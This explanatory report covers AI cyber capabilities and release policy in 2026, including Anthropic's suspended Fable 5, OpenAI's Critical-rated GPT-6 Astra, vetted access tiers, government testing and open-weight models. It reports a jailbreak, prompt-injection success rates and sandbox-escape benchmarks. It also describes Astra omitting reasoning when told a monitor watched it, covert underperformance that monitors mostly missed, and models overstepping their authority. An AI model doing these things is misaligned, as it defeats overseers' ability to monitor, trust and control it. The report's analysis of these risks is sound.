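The release looks abrupt given what Anthropic had said in the weeks before. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On June 2, a week before the release, it said it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. But it had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, and testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Most likely, Anthropic still lacked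 precise safeguards and settled for strong ones, which would explain why Fable 5 blocked so much harmless work.

Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud or social engineering unless malware or some other cyber element is involved, though other classifiers may block such requests.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

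At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

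According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had reported this technique. This explanation comes from Anthropic, which was subject to the order and had an interest in making the problem look small.

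Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything under that standard. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

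By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the reported technique. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the government's decision to these commitments. Anthropic describes the classifier and the commitments but does not say which persuaded officials. The commitments cover much more than the one jailbreak, which suggests that the government wanted more than a fix for it.

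The order also interrupted the defensive work that Mythos 5 was meant for. Partners outside the United States were still waiting to regain access when the controls ended, because Anthropic was coordinating their return with the government.

### From Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5

After the suspension, Anthropic looked for ways to share the model's benefits without handing over the model. In August, it opened Mythos 5 to business customers through Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. A person must approve every patch. Restricting the output limits misuse, so Anthropic has less need to judge each customer's intentions. A list of flaws can still help an attacker, so the tool is meant only for code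 the customer owns.

Anthropic again released Mythos and Fable as a pair for version 5.1. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 was meant for vetted individuals as well as organisations, if Fable's restrictions affected their work.

On October 6, Anthropic replaced its separate arrangements with a Cyber Verification Program that has three levels of access. Security professionals apply for the level that suits their work, and those Anthropic accepts face fewer blocks. All three levels include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access. The later Fable 5.2 again reduced blocking for the public. Within six months, Anthropic had gone from a short list of chosen partners to an application process.

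### Did defenders use the time?

Anthropic said it restricted the model to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

Companies that repaired their own products seem to have moved quickly. Mozilla did so with Firefox, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic did not report in its May update how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed, so these examples may be better than average.

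The figures for open-source software are more complete. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the numbers from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

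The share doubled, but many of the November reports were recent, and their maintainers had little time to respond. It is fairer to count only the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that group, only 39% of the group would have been fixed more than five months later.

Some of those reports were mistaken or duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn findings about five months into the programme. If all of them came from the early group, the maximum share that could have been fixed rises to 47%. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers publish without an advisory. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

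Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger just twice, in bulk, which may explain part of the gap. Until the two agree, outsiders can't confirm the higher number.

The unpatched flaws are probably less dangerous, on average, than Anthropic's ratings imply, and a volunteer who leaves a minor bug for later may be making a reasonable choice. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic had reported much less disagreement with its own contractors in April.

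Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes unpatched bugs, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious ones. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, but the contrast suggests that having paid staff and control over the code sped up repairs more than access to the strongest model did.

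How long defenders kept their head start depends on which attackers they faced. GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by May, completed AISI's simulated company attack about as often as the April version of Mythos Preview, though its public version had safeguards. The attackers recorded that autumn were still using weaker models and mostly known techniques. So the restriction probably gave defenders some extra time, which the large software companies used but most open-source projects couldn't. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about three reported flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, they would have patched roughly 200 more flaws in another two months of delay, with nearly 4,500 reported flaws still unpatched.

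## Releasing a model rated Critical, and access for vetted users

Anthropic released a successor to Claude Mythos Preview to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, even though it gave Astra the highest risk rating in its framework during that time.

### From warning to release

Astra's development slowed partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Astra wasn't involved, but some of its training was paused during the two-week halt in frontier training that followed. OpenAI used the time partly to raise its alignment standards, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

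Astra's hacking ability caused further delay from August 7, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating and paused some internal work. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) overstated the finding by reporting that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, which OpenAI did not claim until September.

OpenAI also held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter conditions for them. It restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on September 3, the day OpenAI published the system card, so most outsiders could examine the detailed evidence only after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

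### Does the evidence fit the definition?

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on tests in which its own experts had Astra work on real products. Astra received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

In the browser test, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file (the 41-hour attack described earlier). In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to root access on a hardened operating system. OpenAI's announcement says that Astra combined several flaws to do this, but its system card says that Astra used one. Either would be a serious result, but the difference matters for judging how hard the task was.

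Astra also did well on Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges involving software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own agents. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs alone, because it surrounds them with further layers of containment.

The case for a Critical rating by the first route is weakest on the number of hardened systems. That route requires zero-day exploits for many of them, but the expert tests that OpenAI describes in detail cover only two. The Sandbox Bench targets and the database and phone flaws that Irregular reported broaden the evidence, but few of them clearly count as hardened.

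The browser result fits the second route better, in which the model carries out a new attack strategy from start to finish given only a broad goal. The experts did ask Astra to adapt its exploit after noticing that the first version of the browser lacked some protections, but they didn't tell it how. A stricter reader could still object that taking over one laboratory machine isn't a complete attack on an organisation. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met.

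Irregular found that Astra's success did not extend to "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict both conditions. This doesn't invalidate OpenAI's successful attempts, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular didn't. But it does make the rating depend heavily on successes that outsiders can't check, since OpenAI has withheld the product names while the flaws may still be unfixed. On balance the rating looks reasonable, and OpenAI would have needed strong safeguards even if it had only been unable to rule out Critical.

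OpenAI's next ratings indicate that a high score on public, possibly memorised flaws isn't enough for a Critical rating. On September 22 it rated a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, High but not Critical. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench's old browser flaws but only 5.5% on the newer set, and it broke one Sandbox Bench target. In the same comparison Astra scored 31.5% on the newer flaws, lower than the 39.0% OpenAI had published earlier but still far above GPT-6 Sol's score.

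### Why a Critical model could still be released

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI considered three disasters in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

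OpenAI argued that the refusals, classifiers and account restrictions described earlier made these outcomes unlikely enough. For harm from the model itself, it relied on Astra's better behaviour in tests and on a monitor that follows the model's reasoning and actions. In office tasks designed to invite mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases under its default instructions, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

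OpenAI also said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards on its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That gives some support for releasing a model with safeguards on, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's own capability tests, which have to run with many of those safeguards off.

The full argument is in an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI published a summary but left out details that could help attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the full argument.

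At launch, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked exploit creation. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed only 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems.

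### The risks OpenAI admitted

The most important admission in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor could read its reasoning but not its actions. Although nobody asked Astra to hide anything, it wrote down much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks included none at all. A monitor with access to the actions as well caught every attack. The monitor on Astra's public version has access to both, which makes this result less worrying. But an attack on a decoy is easy to recognise, and subtler misconduct might look like normal work.

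AISI also estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing down its reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol could do this only for problems that take people under 4 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it didn't directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

Deliberate underperformance may be a bigger problem for future ratings. When OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Underperformance can't have lowered Astra's cyber rating, which was already at the top of the scale, but the difficulty of detecting it weakens OpenAI's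 evidence that Astra is below its thresholds for other risks.

The external monitor has gaps besides its delay in reacting. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user can sometimes review a paused action and let the agent continue. But some API requests carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into one task or pause that task automatically.

Outsiders may also take over an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan tested this with 1,810 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But determined attackers can make more than 15 attempts.

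### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI held back Astra's next version over concerns about its alignment rather than its hacking ability. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

The two decisions are consistent. OpenAI can limit misuse of a skilled model by blocking requests and choosing who may use it, but those measures do little to stop an agent from overstepping while it works for a vetted, honest user. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended partly on the model's good behaviour, and a successor with similar skills that behaved worse would have undermined that case. A cyber rating alone is therefore a poor guide to whether OpenAI will release a model.

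### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for vetted users started as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster*, it had three levels of access in May 2026. Everyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5. Verified defenders could use the same model for work such as analysing malware or testing patches, and a few specialists could try a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. Neowin reports that OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders in June.

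On August 10, OpenAI reorganised vetted access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests, but the model still refused requests it had been trained to refuse. Daybreak Red offered separate models trained specifically for security work, which refuse far less. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders and Red to those who develop exploits or carry out authorised attacks.

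OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors their use and requires legal attestations, which are formal declarations it can hold them to. From September 1, individual members had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. OpenAI says it is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and places.

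These controls make it harder for strangers to get access and easier to trace a member who misuses the model. They don't prove that a member has permission to attack a particular system. A real penetration tester could pass every identity check and then use the model to attack a company that hadn't authorized the test. In August, OpenAI left customers to do much of the work of keeping agents within their limits. It advised them to isolate the agent and define which systems it could touch, and it strongly encouraged them to turn on a review of risky commands but didn't require it.

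Organisations without their own security specialists may get access indirectly. Business Standard lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and others as partners that can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services. The models stay with the partner, so a hospital could hire one of these firms to test its systems without handling the model. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, partners can have either Blue or Red access, depending on their needs. This arrangement extends the benefits beyond vetted users, but gives large security firms more influence over who receives them.

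### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI published figures for how often its models complete different types of security request. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced requests date from August, and the rest from September.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | | 100% | | 100% | |
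| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% | |
| Simulated attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% | |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | | 3.5% | 95.0% |

The advanced requests include building exploit chains, bypassing login checks and gaining wider permissions on a machine. In one published example, the user asked for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a method, while Sol refused even with Blue access.

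Removing Sol's outer filters raised its completion rate on these requests by only half a percentage point, so the model's own refusals must have blocked nearly all of them. Blue made a much bigger difference to ordinary defensive work. A defender who wants to check whether a flaw is exploitable will usually get help through Blue, but one who wants a complete attack chain will almost always need Red.

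These percentages mostly measure willingness. OpenAI describes the advanced test as measuring how often a model "will respond" to a request, which doesn't establish that the model's exploit would work against a real target. Sol's 2% also doesn't mean that it could do only 2% of the work. With Blue access, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under the usual limit of 300 turns, and on a test of finding flaws and writing reports. These results contradict the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that GPT-5.6-Cyber won every comparison.

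### GPT-6 Cyber and the complaint about Blue

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. Selected Red customers got it first, and International Business Times reports that all approved Red customers were to get access over the next few weeks. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. According to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber*, it cost $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview.

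The difference between Blue and Red was again very large. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber's only failure was an exploit that it couldn't get to work remotely, which implies that there were about 20 tasks. Its score therefore reflects skill as well as willingness, but we can't infer Astra's skill from its refusals.

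OpenAI added safeguards suited to a model that seldom refuses requests. The system checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, which makes a stolen login less useful elsewhere. OpenAI also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

That last restriction can affect defenders too. When the industrial security company Dragos tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, the model found two unknown flaws in software that manages the settings of protective relays, which control when circuit breakers cut the power. Knowing about such flaws helps both operators and saboteurs. OpenAI refined its safeguards after these tests.

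GPT-6 Cyber also stayed within its limits more often than GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, it overstepped in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, it didn't overstep at all. A single failure in about 1,400 runs would give a rate of 0.07%, so OpenAI must have done at least about that many without the instructions. If it did the same number with them, a true failure rate of 0.2% could still have produced no failures. The Vanguard USA (2026), relaying CyberScoop, reports that the model's training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Good behaviour in similar tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

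Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them behind attackers, who can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. The completion rates support part of this complaint. An attacker's model may attempt every step of an intrusion, while a defender with Blue access has to stop or find another tool when the work involves chained exploits. But a model that doesn't refuse can still be weak, and most of the attackers recorded that autumn were using cheap, weak models. Defenders with Blue access probably have the stronger tool for checking individual flaws and writing patches.

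Vetted access matters most in an emergency, when there is no time to apply. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Blue fixes a gap that had left Hugging Face's responders unable to use frontier models during the July break-in. It does so only for organisations that have already passed the checks. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. This should help with the cost, but each organisation will still need approval and someone who knows how to use the results.

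### Google's restricted releases

Google has also limited access to a Gemini model for cybersecurity, much as OpenAI does with Red. Business Today reported that Google restricted initial access to its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon too when it announced the model on September 30. Because Argon is a general model, the restriction also delays ordinary work, whereas OpenAI released Astra more widely and blocked particular functions.

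A restricted initial release isn't evidence that Argon has reached Google's critical level for hacking. Google can skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, so it might give a small group access to a model before it knows how dangerous the model is.

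## Government tests, legal duties and open-weight models

Laboratories decide under their own policies whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders can influence that decision by testing the model beforehand, and governments can also ask for a delay or pass a law.

### Who tests a model before release

The British government began testing frontier models in November 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024.

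CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

Taxpayers fund both institutes. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. CAISI had no permanent director and a new name, CAISSI, whose last three letters stand for "Standards for Super Intelligence". Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money.

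CAISI has also stopped publishing its results, and by August members of Congress were asking why. AISI still publishes detailed reports on named models. Without published results from CAISI, the public learns about its findings mainly from the companies it tested. Anthropic, for example, paraphrased CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards.

Private testers depend more on the laboratories, which AP notes can limit their access or skip their evaluations. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, and OpenAI could redact parts of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

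None of these testers can stop a launch, but a company may delay one because of a bad result, or a government may intervene by other means.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The best evidence is OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which states that the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners "at their request". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had reported the request a day earlier, citing one unnamed source. It attributed the request to the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and said this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

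It is less clear how much control the government had over who got the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer, which would amount to a veto. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean sending officials a list of names.

The preview began on June 26. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by July 7, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with officials.

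OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical. In its tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but didn't produce a complete exploit chain on its own. OpenAI accepted the delay as the best path to a wide release, but objected to making such a process the default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's export control directive, which AP (2026) described as effectively a ban, had taken its competitor Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours.

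### How the federal review works

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the formal process. It told agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses these benchmarks to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

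All of this is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, and that a May draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although some reports, including one from DW, count them back from public release. If partners have the model for two weeks, as they did with Sol, officials could have it about six weeks before the public does.

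The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

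Officials have good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because public ones such as ExploitBench's end up in training data. That doesn't justify hiding the test procedure. If they hide the procedure, outsiders can't tell whether they treat competing companies alike, which matters when a two-week delay can affect sales.

In September, six companies signed a separate White House accord. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that the one-page document calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee, but creates no enforceable requirements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each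 company will hire its own auditor, as with financial audits, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (broadly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These signatories must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the European Commission's AI Office on how they assessed and reduced the risks of each new model.

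Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model, but the Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model and fine it if it refuses, which comes close to a power to block a release.

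California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach.

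California's definition of catastrophic risk covers hacking better than persuasion. It applies to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack directed by people, like the GTG-1002 campaign, might therefore fall outside the definition however much damage it did. Theft by deception can count if a model commits it on its own, but the definition doesn't mention swaying an election. The European code is the only one of these rules that treats manipulation as a separate risk.

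The duty to follow a published framework gives some legal force to thresholds that companies wrote themselves. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguer thresholds, because they are less likely to violate one that leaves a lot to their judgement.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

All these reviews and restrictions work best while the developer controls the only copies of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights on July 27, according to Forkast. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

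Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 earned only partial credit because it never managed to run its own code using any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so with 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

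These results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

In July AISI also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with an older closed model of similar ability and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a gap of five months. AISI concluded that the two models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January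 and September 2025.

That range seems to understate DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was probably more than seven months. Kimi K3 fits the range better. It came out about five months after Opus 4.6 and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16.

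The method can only measure the lag behind closed models that open-weight models have already matched. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was still far behind it at writing exploits. GLM 5.3 later showed signs that it could attack old versions of Firefox, but this is weak evidence that it had caught up, because it had the patches to work from.

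Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. Based on advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repeated runs help only with tasks the model sometimes completes.

### Why a release cannot be undone

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can pass copies on, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or switch the model off. Downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would remain usable even if Moonshot deleted its own files or European authorities ordered a recall.

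Refusal training remains in the released weights, but users can often remove it by training the model a little further. Sometimes repeating the request is enough, as when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks and the testers just asked again a few times.

A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. Leaving dangerous material out of training works poorly as a way to limit hacking ability, but the developer can offer the model through its own service first and watch how people use it. It can also imitate an attacker by removing the model's refusals, training it to hack as well as possible, and testing the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, and concluded that even the altered version stayed below the company's High level. If the altered version had been too dangerous, keeping the weights private would have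 been the only reliable safeguard.

### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. A few months is a long time for a company like Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in time for one release. An organisation that relies on others to fix its software may gain little from it. A water company might, for example, be able to shut down its control system for updates only once a year. If restricted access were equally likely to start at any time of year, a four-month period would include the shutdown one time in three, and a seven-month period a little more than half the time. The supplier would also need to have finished the patch before the shutdown.

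The June executive order directed officials to make security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, with access to covered frontier models where appropriate. It also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches matter most. The order didn't provide money for this, and a small hospital also needs someone to install the patches.

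The case for gaining time is weaker for persuasion than for hacking. Developers can patch a browser in a few months, but there is no equivalent fix for people's susceptibility to manipulation. Organisations can use the time to adopt logins that a phishing site can't steal, which protects accounts but does nothing about political manipulation.

Supporters of open weights reply that irreversibility is also a benefit. Nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital runs on its own computers, whereas Fable 5's users lost access for 18 days without warning. The hospital can also search its booking system for flaws without sending the code to another company or applying for vetted access. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

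This reply is strongest while open-weight models are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws and write patches, and cheaper models already do much of that. Attackers need working exploits, and the strongest closed models had their largest lead in writing these in mid-2026. An open-weight model that could write complete exploits for hardened targets would still help defenders, but it would give attackers much more than they have now, and nobody could withdraw it after release.
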